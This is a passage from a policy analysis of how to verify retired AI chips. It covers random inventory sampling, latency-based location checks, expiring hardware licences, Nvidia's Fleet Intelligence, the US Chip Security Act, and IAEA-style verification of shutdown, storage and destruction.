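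Larger diversions are much easier to catch. Tom's Hardware reports charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. At eight chips each, those would hold about 7,300 chips. If that many were missing from a register of one million, a verifier would need only about 410 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

At a single small site, a full count may be simpler than a sample. If ten chips out of 1,000 are missing, the verifier has to check about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This is slightly fewer than the formula gives, because the verifier never draws the same chip twice. If only one chip is missing, the verifier has to check 950. The 1,000 chips sit in 125 servers, which a small team could probably open and count in a few days.

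Honest errors make mismatches harder to interpret. If half a percent of the entries are wrong by mistake, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one such error. A missing chip should therefore start an inquiry, and the verifier needs to know the ordinary error rate to tell a careless operator from a dishonest one.

### Why one visit is not enough

The formula applies only if inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing. A US indictment from 2026, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, suggests that inspectors can be deceived. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm.

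If inspectors overlook half of such replicas, the number of checks needed to detect a 1% loss doubles to about 600. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining labels for tampering, confirming that the equipment works, and checking the identity of the people who show inspectors around. Confirming that equipment works is harder at a retired site because it should be switched off, so inspectors may have to ask for a few of the chosen servers to be turned on.

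An operator can also remove genuine servers the day after a visit, so repeated checks are more useful than one thorough inspection. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Four such rounds over a year raise that chance to 98%, provided that the chips stay missing and the operator cannot predict the dates.

### Chips that were never on the list

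Random checks of the register cannot find unregistered chips, because p includes only registered chips that are missing. A verifier could inspect every entry and find every chip in its place, yet still miss a warehouse of unregistered chips.

Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, the agency began to draw on much broader information about each state.

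Epoch AI's ownership data give a rough idea of how much a census would have to add. Of the 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million (78%) have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million or so to China without naming companies, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These totals are a snapshot from 2026. Epoch launched the dataset in April, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and plans to keep updating it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, presents a companion dataset that estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use but does not identify the missing owners.

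Epoch AI (2026) can leave a chip's owner unidentified even when nobody is hiding the chip, because it estimates ownership from revenue rather than by tracing individual serial numbers. It starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. A university cluster described on a public website can therefore be counted among the unidentified chips because no analyst wrote about the purchase.

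The reverse error matters more for retired hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that may remain without a known owner as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if the known owners still have their chips. The Dell servers had a known buyer in Singapore but were in Shanghai. If the owners of the 15.7 million chips lost track of 1% through resale and disposal, another 157,000 chips would be unaccounted for, about 150 times the number in the 1,030-chip example.

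Concentrated ownership makes a census more manageable. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Reliable inventories from these five companies would cover most of it, including many of the chips that will be retired in the next few years.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Neither the United States nor Malaysia appears to have a general duty to register AI chips by serial number. What exists in American law is a set of narrower duties, which Avellar and Grunewald describe:

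- Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. BIS and customs officials can read these filings, but the public can't.
- Licence applications state the quantity of chips and the intended user.
- Exporters keep records of their transactions, but the general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs.
- Foreign data centres with a special approval, called Data Center Validated End Users, keep inventory logs and report twice a year.
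- Chip factories report every quarter on certain customers that design chips.

Only the inventory logs would be likely to show that a chip had been retired. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November regulation changed how foreign data centres are approved, so the duty they describe may not have survived in the same form. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American companies had to notify the government of large data centres, but the executive order that required this is no longer in force.

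The November regulation relies on licences and does not set up a register. A data centre that applies for one of these licences will presumably have to describe its chips, but the procedure is unsettled. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive complaining of "no guidance on execution".

Malaysia has told local data centres that use chips of "five nanometres and below" to follow the American rules, according to The Rakyat Post. The figure refers to the generation of the manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. As reported, the instruction would cover the H100 but not the seven-nanometre A100, so it would leave out the older chips most likely to be retired. The Rakyat Post also writes that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. This seems to conflict with Malaysia's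 existing controls on the export and transit of American AI chips, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.

The Malaysian trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its buyers in the country and share its customer checks, which suggests that the government lacks a full list. The planned data centre bill could change that, and so could the US Chip Security Act for exported chips, but neither is law yet.

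### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The first practical objection is a lack of staff. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not be enough. They propose sharing the work with exporters and independent auditors, and using language models to review documents. BIS would have to accredit those auditors, and no accreditation system exists. Avellar and Grunewald would also begin random returns in only a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office needs secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

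Sampling makes checking cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of keeping the register. Thousands of small owners would have to report every sale and repair, even for hardware that has lost most of its value. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal, commercial and political obstacles, but they concede that these may stop a scheme before any technical limit does. For example, a Malaysian firm that wants more Nvidia hardware might agree to send a chip to an American embassy, but China is unlikely to accept that condition in a treaty between equals. An international body would have to receive the chips instead.

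Companies also have reasons to keep the record secret. A complete register would show competitors how much computing capacity each firm has, and would show a hostile government where that capacity is located. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest using technology that confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it, and requiring several parties to approve before anyone acts on a finding.

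Confidential records are already normal in this trade, as the export filings show. Gigabyte could refuse to name its customer to Bloomberg and still give the name to a regulator. A register could work the same way, with each company seeing only its own entries and the verifier seeing only the serial numbers it has drawn for checking. Someone would still hold the whole list centrally, and that list would be a valuable target for spies.

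Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to the use of thousands of chips for several months, to spare smaller users. A register with the same limit would have a gap, because people often sell retired hardware in small lots. A company could sell 5,000 registered chips to a hundred buyers, each below the limit, and a later buyer could then buy them all. Rules could exempt small owners from inspections but still require them to report sales.

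## Location checks and licences built into chips

A register lists where each chip should be, but inspectors can visit only some of the addresses. Location verification checks an address remotely by sending the chip a message and timing its reply. A chipmaker could also build in a licence that expires, so the chip stops working unless somebody renews the licence. A location check can at best detect reactivation, whereas an expiring licence could prevent it.

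### How a chip proves where it is

Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that relies on a secret key inside the chip and on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip uses its secret key to turn the number into a signature, a code that nobody without the key can produce.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
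4. The server confirms which chip signed the number and records how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, an operator can't reuse an old reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware (low-level software stored on the chip) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. They rate the method highly effective and not invasive, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

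A location check does not show what a chip is computing. If an operator secretly restarted a retired chip in its original rack, the check would correctly show that the chip had not moved.

### What a 10-millisecond reply rules out

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, half of that time is available for each direction:

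Greatest distance = (10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in under 38 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a round trip over fibre would take at least that long.

The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment holds data briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays took up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 4, and the chip is within 400 km. But the verifier can't safely subtract the 6 milliseconds, because a chip with a more direct route could be further away and reply in the same time, so it has to accept the 1,000 km limit. A very cautious verifier would use 1,500 km, since a microwave link carries signals at almost the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

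A late reply is much less informative, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could add delay to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast links to make it appear closer. Fast links would fool a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that uses a limit based on the speed of light.

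A limit of 1,000 km is too coarse near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend many landmark servers near high-risk countries. The verifier can then draw a circle around each server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

### When a chip doesn't answer

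A chip can reply to a location check only when it has power, a network connection and the right software. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is where many retired chips are. A chip that does not reply may be in storage, broken or deliberately hidden.

At a known site, the verifier should expect no reply from chips declared off, and a signed reply would prove that somebody had switched one on. Chips declared idle can reply only if the operator leaves them connected, which conflicts with the simplest network rule for a retired site, to unplug every cable. An agreement could allow one slow link and require that it carry only location checks.

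Counting the crates of chips declared to be in storage would usually be easier than powering up a sample to run a location check. If a chip that nobody has accounted for doesn't respond to a check, that is almost no evidence of whether it is in use, because a hidden cluster can train a model without an outside connection and a connected server can ignore the landmark's messages.

The number of chips that go silent can still be informative across a large fleet. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, an operator with 100,000 chips should lose about 450 a year. If it also reported 1,030 working chips as broken in one year, the total would be more than three times the expected number. Spread over five years, the same false reports would add only 206 a year, which could be mistaken for the effect of a bad batch. The verifier would have to ask to see the broken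 chips to find out whether the reports were true.

### Licences that expire

Expiring licences would give owners much less reason to keep a chip out of contact. Before running a job, the chip, or a security processor attached to it, would check for a digital licence that identifies the chip, sets a limit on its use and is signed by the licensing authority. At that limit, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until the owner obtained a new licence. The authority could require a location check or an inspection before renewing.

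Meters and location checks can only alert people, who then have to find the hardware and act. A licence is one of the few methods that could stop the use of a chip that nobody knows is missing, as long as the thief cannot renew the licence or disable the mechanism that enforces it.

The limit could be a date or an amount of computation. A date requires a clock that the operator can't set back, and a chip in storage needs a battery to keep that clock running. A limit on computation needs no clock, but a stored chip keeps whatever allowance it had left. Suppose 1,030 chips with the speed of an A100 went into storage with 30 days of allowance each. At 40% utilisation, they could still perform:

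1,030 × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2,592,000 s ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is over three times the draft treaty's threshold for further training of an existing model. A seven-day allowance would permit about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, slightly below the threshold. A rule for retired hardware should therefore cancel any remaining allowance when the owner takes a chip out of service.

The most developed proposal for this kind of control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor", built into the device, that can make verifiable claims about the AI chip's past and future behaviour. The processor could also be used for operating licences. Scher and Thiergart add that a tamper-detecting enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tried to open the enclosure.

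### What exists so far

No AI chip on sale is known to have an expiring licence of this kind. Nvidia does ship Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program for data centres, and some of the parts that a location check would need.

| Feature | Stage in early December 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring through Fleet Intelligence | Shipped | Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
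| Signed proof of identity and unaltered firmware through Fleet Intelligence | Shipped | Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Location from reply times | Rudimentary prototype; Nvidia is developing its own version | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia's version reportedly starts with Blackwell |
| FlexHEG with operating licences | Design on paper | None |

The H100 prototype, which Avellar and Grunewald mention, shows that the basic exchange works on hardware already in use, but not that it would withstand a state that controlled the building and the network.

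### Nvidia's location software

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service for customers who wanted to keep their chips healthy. In announcing it, the company stressed that customers would install the service themselves and that Nvidia's chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

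The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads data such as temperature, power and errors and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but cannot change the server's settings. Chips from the two newest generations also sign a report on their firmware and configuration. Nvidia's service compares the report with expected values and records a pass or fail. These checks run daily or on request.

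On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The stated purpose is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers are supposed to use the software to show US export officials which chips they have and where. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

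It is unclear how the software will establish a location. According to Nvidia's technical description, it groups servers by the place where the customer enrolled them. The description does not mention measuring reply times. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor an exact method. If the location is only a label that the customer enters, the software does not verify it. A signed report would prove that a particular chip was running unaltered firmware, but not where the chip was, since it could produce the same report in another country.

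Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Coverage will grow, but mostly among companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A second-hand buyer who never deals with Nvidia has much less reason to install the software.

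### What can be added to older chips

Older chips have fewer of these features. Fleet Intelligence does not cover the A100 at all. The A100 also predates Nvidia's main system for signed reports, which arrived with the H100 as part of "confidential computing", a set of features that protect data while a chip is processing it. The H100 and H200 have that system, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it to check them. Nvidia's strongest checks therefore will not cover most retired hardware until owners start retiring Blackwell chips.

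Avellar and Grunewald propose a firmware update that would let chips respond to landmark servers automatically, with each chip's key stored in a trusted platform module (a small security processor) or something similar. On chips that already have a protected key, such as the H100, the update mainly has to add the software for the exchange. An A100 might have to use the security processor on its server's main board. This check would prove where the server was, but not that the original A100s were still inside it.

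Somebody must also power up stored hardware to install a firmware update, and an owner who plans to use chips secretly will leave the old firmware in place. Updates are therefore most useful to honest owners who want to show that their chips have not moved.

FlexHEGs have the same problem, since existing chips would lack them. Aarne and Petrie call for an international registry covering chip factories, data centres and AI chips without a guarantee processor. One of the main threats they identify is someone legally stockpiling older chips and then using them to train forbidden models. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing capacity would probably remain, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. That seems reasonable if those models need far more hardware than anyone could hide. The argument is weaker for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about a thousand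 A100s could reach in 90 days, or for inference on a finished model.

A recall would go further than a census by requiring owners to hand in older chips to be modified, exchanged or destroyed. It would cover only the chips declared in the census. Owners would presumably want compensation, so a recall would cost more if used chips were selling at high prices.

The alternative is to retrofit existing chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside each chip to report its location. They also think engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Aarne and Petrie suggest security costing 5–10% of a chip's price would be tolerable. At the 2026 peak price, one A100 in an eight-chip server was worth about $10,250, so the budget for the processor, enclosure and labour would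 be roughly $500 to $1,000. Retrofitting all 20.2 million frontier chips at 10,000 a day would take about five and a half years.

A retrofit may not be worthwhile for hardware that is supposed to stay retired. It makes most sense for chips that an owner may legitimately want to use again.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act could make some of these checks compulsory for chips abroad. It was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The House then passed its annual defence bill without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The Senate's version of the defence bill did include the Act.

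According to Eastland, the Act had changed very little by the time negotiators agreed on the final package in early December. The Act was not yet law, so the Commerce Department had no rules to issue under it. The department's November regulation on remote access is separate and does not require location checks.

The text Representative Bill Huizenga filed in June, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is a useful guide to what the Act might require, although the final wording may differ. The last column below assumes the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

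| Time limit in the June text | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the checks it plans to require | Late July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | Late September 2027 |
| One year | Final rule and requirement for chips sent abroad | End of 2027 |
| Two years | First assessment of stronger checks | End of 2028 |
| Two years after that assessment | Last date to require the stronger checks | End of 2030 |

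The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the main requirement, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Rehman calls the longer limits excessive but points out that they are maximums, so the department could move faster.

A "chip security mechanism" need not be inside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected that on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers could all qualify. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which might give an operator time to move hardware before a visit. Attestation is especially relevant to retired chips because a US-headquartered company could use it only if it certified that it had secure control over its chips' operation, repair and disposal.

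The June text applies to older chips mainly when they are exported or transferred. An A100 stored in a Malaysian warehouse since 2023 would need no new mechanism until somebody exported or transferred it, even if the final definition covered that model. The department could also verify the location and ownership of covered chips already abroad and keep a record of their current users. If it used this power widely, it would have close to a complete record of American AI chips in foreign countries.

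The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will run) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Expiring licences and compulsory retrofits would therefore need a different legal basis. The text also does not require checks on products that their makers neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, such as gaming cards.

### Disputes over built-in controls

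Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this claim with the open sale of H100s in a Shenzhen market. Nvidia now has its own anti-smuggling programme, which makes the claim hard to defend.

A better objection is that smugglers can stop their chips from responding to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if smugglers can beat it. But a smuggler would lose almost nothing by keeping a chip from responding unless someone followed up on failed checks. The June text would allow a rule requiring companies to report failed checks to export officials after a reasonable time for repairs.

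The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether the technology works, calling the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Both statements could be true, since a company can build a feature without proving that it resists determined tampering.

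Key theft is the most serious technical weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location by having another device near the landmark server sign the replies. If every chip has its own key, however, hiding 1,030 chips would require extracting 1,030 keys. This protection fails if the thief steals the keys in bulk from the manufacturer or takes over the landmark servers. For flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie propose having inspectors watch production and thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. They calculate that this would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

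Whoever issues licences could also use them to switch off a rival's computers. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. They suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This would stop either bloc from secretly approving its own forbidden work, but either could still sabotage the other's devices by making its processor give a different output. They also propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback, which might limit the damage. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them might also help.

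A licensing system could also disrupt honest users by accident. Suppose a training job uses 10,000 chips, each chip renews its licence weekly, and one renewal in 100,000 fails. The job would have about five failed renewals a year, and each could stop every chip. Renewing several days before the licence expires would give staff time to fix the problem. Longer licences would protect honest users better, but they would also give a thief more computing time.

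Customers may worry about security as well as reliability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would create weaknesses in systems that depend on American chips, including allies' systems. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and spyware. That overstates the June wording, which says only that the Act does not direct the department to require such features or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

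The risk also depends on the design. Software that only signs a number gives an attacker less to exploit than a mechanism that can stop the chip, and customers can inspect the public code of Nvidia's agent. If foreign buyers still turned to other suppliers, the June text would let the department waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice.

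## Proving that chips stay off, stay stored or are destroyed

No AI chip on sale is known to have an expiring licence, so an operator who wants to prove that retired chips will not be used again must offer physical evidence. The operator can switch the chips off and leave them in place, move them to monitored storage or destroy them. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly an operator could reverse each step for about 1,000 chips.

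| End state | What reversing it takes | Likely time | What the verifier watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off in place | Closing the breakers and reconnecting cables | Hours | Power feeds, meters, breakers, network ports |
| Monitored storage | Moving the servers and providing racks, power, cooling and networking | Days to weeks | Seals, doors, serial numbers |
| Destroyed | Buying other chips | Depends on the market | The destruction itself |

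### How often someone has to look

The interval between checks has to be shorter than the time an operator needs to break the rule and hide the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar reasoning, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. It typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to notice a theft before a state could finish a weapon.

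For chips, the time available is the time needed to restart them plus the time needed to run the forbidden job. At 40% utilisation, the running times are:

| Restarted A100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,030 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 10,300 | 22 hours | 9 days |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets these two totals as its limits for further training and for new models. Inspectors visiting monthly would catch 1,030 chips well before they reached the higher limit. But the operator could close the breakers after one visit, run a nine-day job and open them again before the next.

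If the same chips were in storage and took three weeks to reinstall, the job would take 30 days, and the operator would then have to return the chips to storage. Inspectors on a monthly schedule would probably find the crates missing. Regular visits and good seals are therefore often enough for stored chips, but chips switched off in place need instruments that record continuously.

### Switched off in place

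Scher and Thiergart rate an emergency shutdown as highly feasible and expect governments could arrange one in less than a year. The operator disconnects the building from its main and backup power supplies. The verifier confirms this from the building's power draw, what it knows about on-site generators and possibly thermal images. If the building also houses ordinary servers, a complete shutdown would harm people whose work has nothing to do with AI. The operator could instead unplug only the AI servers, and cameras or inspectors could confirm it.

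Inspectors would probably open the breakers, fix a numbered seal to each one, remove the network cables and leave a meter on the supply. A rack that is fully off leaves much less room for hidden work than an idle one, so any unexplained load would justify a visit.

One of these measures can detect what another misses. If the operator ran a new cable around a sealed breaker, the seal would stay intact and the old meter would read zero, but a camera could record the work. It could also record someone removing the servers. A tamper-proof enclosure around each server would offer more protection, but Baker and colleagues list suitable enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

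Article VII of the draft treaty, a research proposal and not an agreement between states, would require verified shutdown in some cases. If the treaty's technical body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance about how hardware was being used, the operator would have to power the hardware off. Inspectors or another approved method would then have to verify "continually" that it was not running. The draft does not define "continually", but for a site with 10,300 A100s it would have to mean at least daily, because those chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in 22 hours.

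Weak verification methods trigger the shutdown, even if the operator has done nothing suspicious. An honest company whose work was unusually hard to check could therefore lose the use of its chips until the methods improved. Scher and Thiergart warn that shutdowns could be very costly where the chips support valuable or critical services. That concern mostly doesn't apply to hardware the owner has already retired.

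Removing chips from their servers makes a shutdown easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to operate, so chips stacked on a table are visibly not running. An inspector can confirm this through a camera, without a power baseline or a precise meter. The camera also shows that the chips are still in the building, which a zero reading on a power meter does not.

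It cannot show that the objects on the table are the registered chips, or that they are real chips. Handling them can also damage them, which matters if the owner wants to keep them as spares. Some A100s are plug-in cards that can run in an ordinary workstation, so the verifier would still have to notice if a few disappeared.

### In monitored storage

The IAEA has long checked stored material without counting it repeatedly. Its inspectors count the material once, place it in containers that reveal tampering, and often point cameras at the containers. Baker explains that if neither the containers nor the cameras show signs of access, the agency can conclude that the earlier count is still correct. This reduces the number of inspections and avoids handling dangerous material.

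This system includes more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Tracking chips would not require a vastly bigger system. If a sealed shipping container held 50 servers with eight chips each, the 1,030 A100s would fit in three containers. Even all 20.2 million frontier chips would need only about 50,500 containers, roughly twice the number of IAEA seals, and most of those chips are not retired. With containers this large, however, one broken seal would force inspectors to check 400 chips again.

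The verifier's hardest task is to confirm that a crate contains real chips before it is sealed, because a seal protects replicas just as well. Serial numbers are too easy to copy to prove this. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would take one to three years to give each chip a secure identity, based on a secret key or on tiny physical differences between chips.

These checks work only on a powered chip, so inspectors could test the chips in their racks, then watch the operator pack and seal them. For A100s without a suitable key, inspectors could have a random sample of servers run a known calculation at full speed. A non-working replica would fail, but the test would not prove which A100 had passed.

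The verifier also has to protect its own equipment. Baker describes IAEA seals with identifiers that are hard to counterfeit, cameras with devices that reveal tampering, and checks that the recorded data is authentic.

Inspectors could monitor exits as they did under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union posted 30 monitors at a time to live near certain missile plants. The monitors watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Negotiators dropped the practice in a later arms treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

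An AI chip is small enough to carry out in a backpack, so monitors would have to search people as well as lorries. That is practical at a warehouse with few visitors but much harder at a busy data centre with repair crews and deliveries. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect that the fences and cameras data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

The draft treaty would support these checks with rules on where chips may be and when they may move. Article V gives each country 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register, and requires it to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, a country would have to give 14 days' notice, obtain approval and let inspectors watch the move. Taking chips out of a warehouse without notice would therefore breach the treaty even if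 nobody knew where they were going. Only emergency moves for safety or security could be reported afterwards.

Storage would offer little protection during the first few months. Under the schedule that accompanies the draft, authorities would register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100 and smaller ones over the first two years. The 1,030 A100s count as about 325 H100-equivalents. If they started running on the day the treaty took effect, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on day 90, ten days before the deadline for registering them.

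### Closed down or decommissioned

Nuclear safeguards distinguish two kinds of inactive site. At a closed-down facility, operations have stopped and the nuclear material has gone, but the equipment remains, so the facility could restart. At a decommissioned facility, the owner has removed or disabled the equipment needed to operate it.

Nuclear facilities can still face inspection after they are decommissioned. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and Baker lists decommissioned facilities among the places those states must report. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, inspectors may seek access to confirm that a facility really is decommissioned, normally with 24 hours' notice.

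By analogy, an empty data hall that still has its transformers and chillers is closed down, and one without them is closer to being decommissioned. But chips are more like the nuclear material than the building, because an owner can use them elsewhere. Dismantling a data centre does not show what happened to its servers, so a verifier needs separate records for the building and the chips. The draft treaty similarly allows monitoring of a chip factory to end once the owner has decommissioned or converted it under supervision, but counts a retired chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

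Chips are harder to control than nuclear material in several ways. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and inspectors can find particles of them by wiping surfaces. A chip that has passed through a room leaves no comparable trace. There are also millions of AI chips, and a thief can sell them to ordinary businesses.

The number of chips that poses a risk also changes over time. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, although critics consider its estimates several times too high. The equivalent for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days is 1,030 A100s. Fewer chips would be needed as algorithms improved, so a warehouse with unchanged security would become less safe unless its chips deteriorated faster than algorithms improved.

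### Destroying a chip so that it cannot return

A chip counts as destroyed only if no workshop can repair it. Workshops can already move a processor to a new board, so cutting the connectors, burning out the power circuit or snapping the board may leave the processor usable. The operator should crush or shred the processor itself and its attached memory. Disabling a chip through software would be weaker, because someone might restore it.

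A witnessed destruction could work as follows:

1. The owner sends the verifier the serial numbers of the boards and processors.
2. Inspectors match each item to the register and test a sample of those that are supposed to work.
3. The operator removes the processors and shreds them while the inspectors watch.
4. The inspectors check the fragments and keep any intact processor under seal until it has gone through again.
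5. The verifier issues a certificate and marks each chip as destroyed in the register.

Inspectors have to check a chip's identity before it is shredded because it is hard to identify from fragments. Suppose an operator bought 50 dead A100s, put the labels of 50 working ones on them and handed them in. Inspectors would see 50 real processors shredded and record the 50 working chips as destroyed. Testing would expose the swap if the operator had declared the chips working. If it had declared them broken, inspectors would expect them to fail, so they would need a way to identify a processor without switching it on.

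Article V, paragraph 7 of the draft treaty covers retired chips. Countries may destroy AI chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and must file a destruction certificate with the technical body. Without supervision, an owner could report stolen or hidden chips as destroyed. The paragraph also bans salvaging or reselling components from this hardware without permission.

The draft leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. The paragraph also sets no minimum size, although other rules in the same article apply only above 16 H100-equivalents. Read literally, it would require supervision when a university throws away one broken card. The annex would need a simple route for these cases, such as a collection point where staff destroy many small deliveries together.

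### Buying broken chips

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility. They rate storage and compensation programmes as very useful for helping a government find domestic clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which satellites and power records are likely to miss. They consider such programmes less useful for convincing other countries, because a state that wanted to keep a secret stockpile would leave it out of its own programme. Buying up dead chips would also make it harder to obtain decoys for the swap described above.

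The price offered for dead chips would have to compete with what repair workshops could pay. An A100 sold for about 75,000 yuan at the 2026 peak, and one Shenzhen firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a repair. A repairer could therefore pay up to 55,000 to 65,000 yuan ($7,500 to $8,900) for a dead chip and still break even. This is an upper limit, because some repairs fail and the server price includes other parts. A treaty would also reduce legal demand. Even so, an offer based on scrap value would probably attract only chips that nobody could repair.

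### What ordinary disposal paperwork proves

Companies already receive certificates when they dispose of servers, but the main purpose is usually to show that customers' data did not leave with the hardware, rather than to show what happened to the chips. Widely used guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes three ways to protect that data, called clear, purge and destroy. Clearing typically overwrites the data. Purging uses stronger methods intended to prevent recovery even in a laboratory. Destroying also makes the storage medium unusable.

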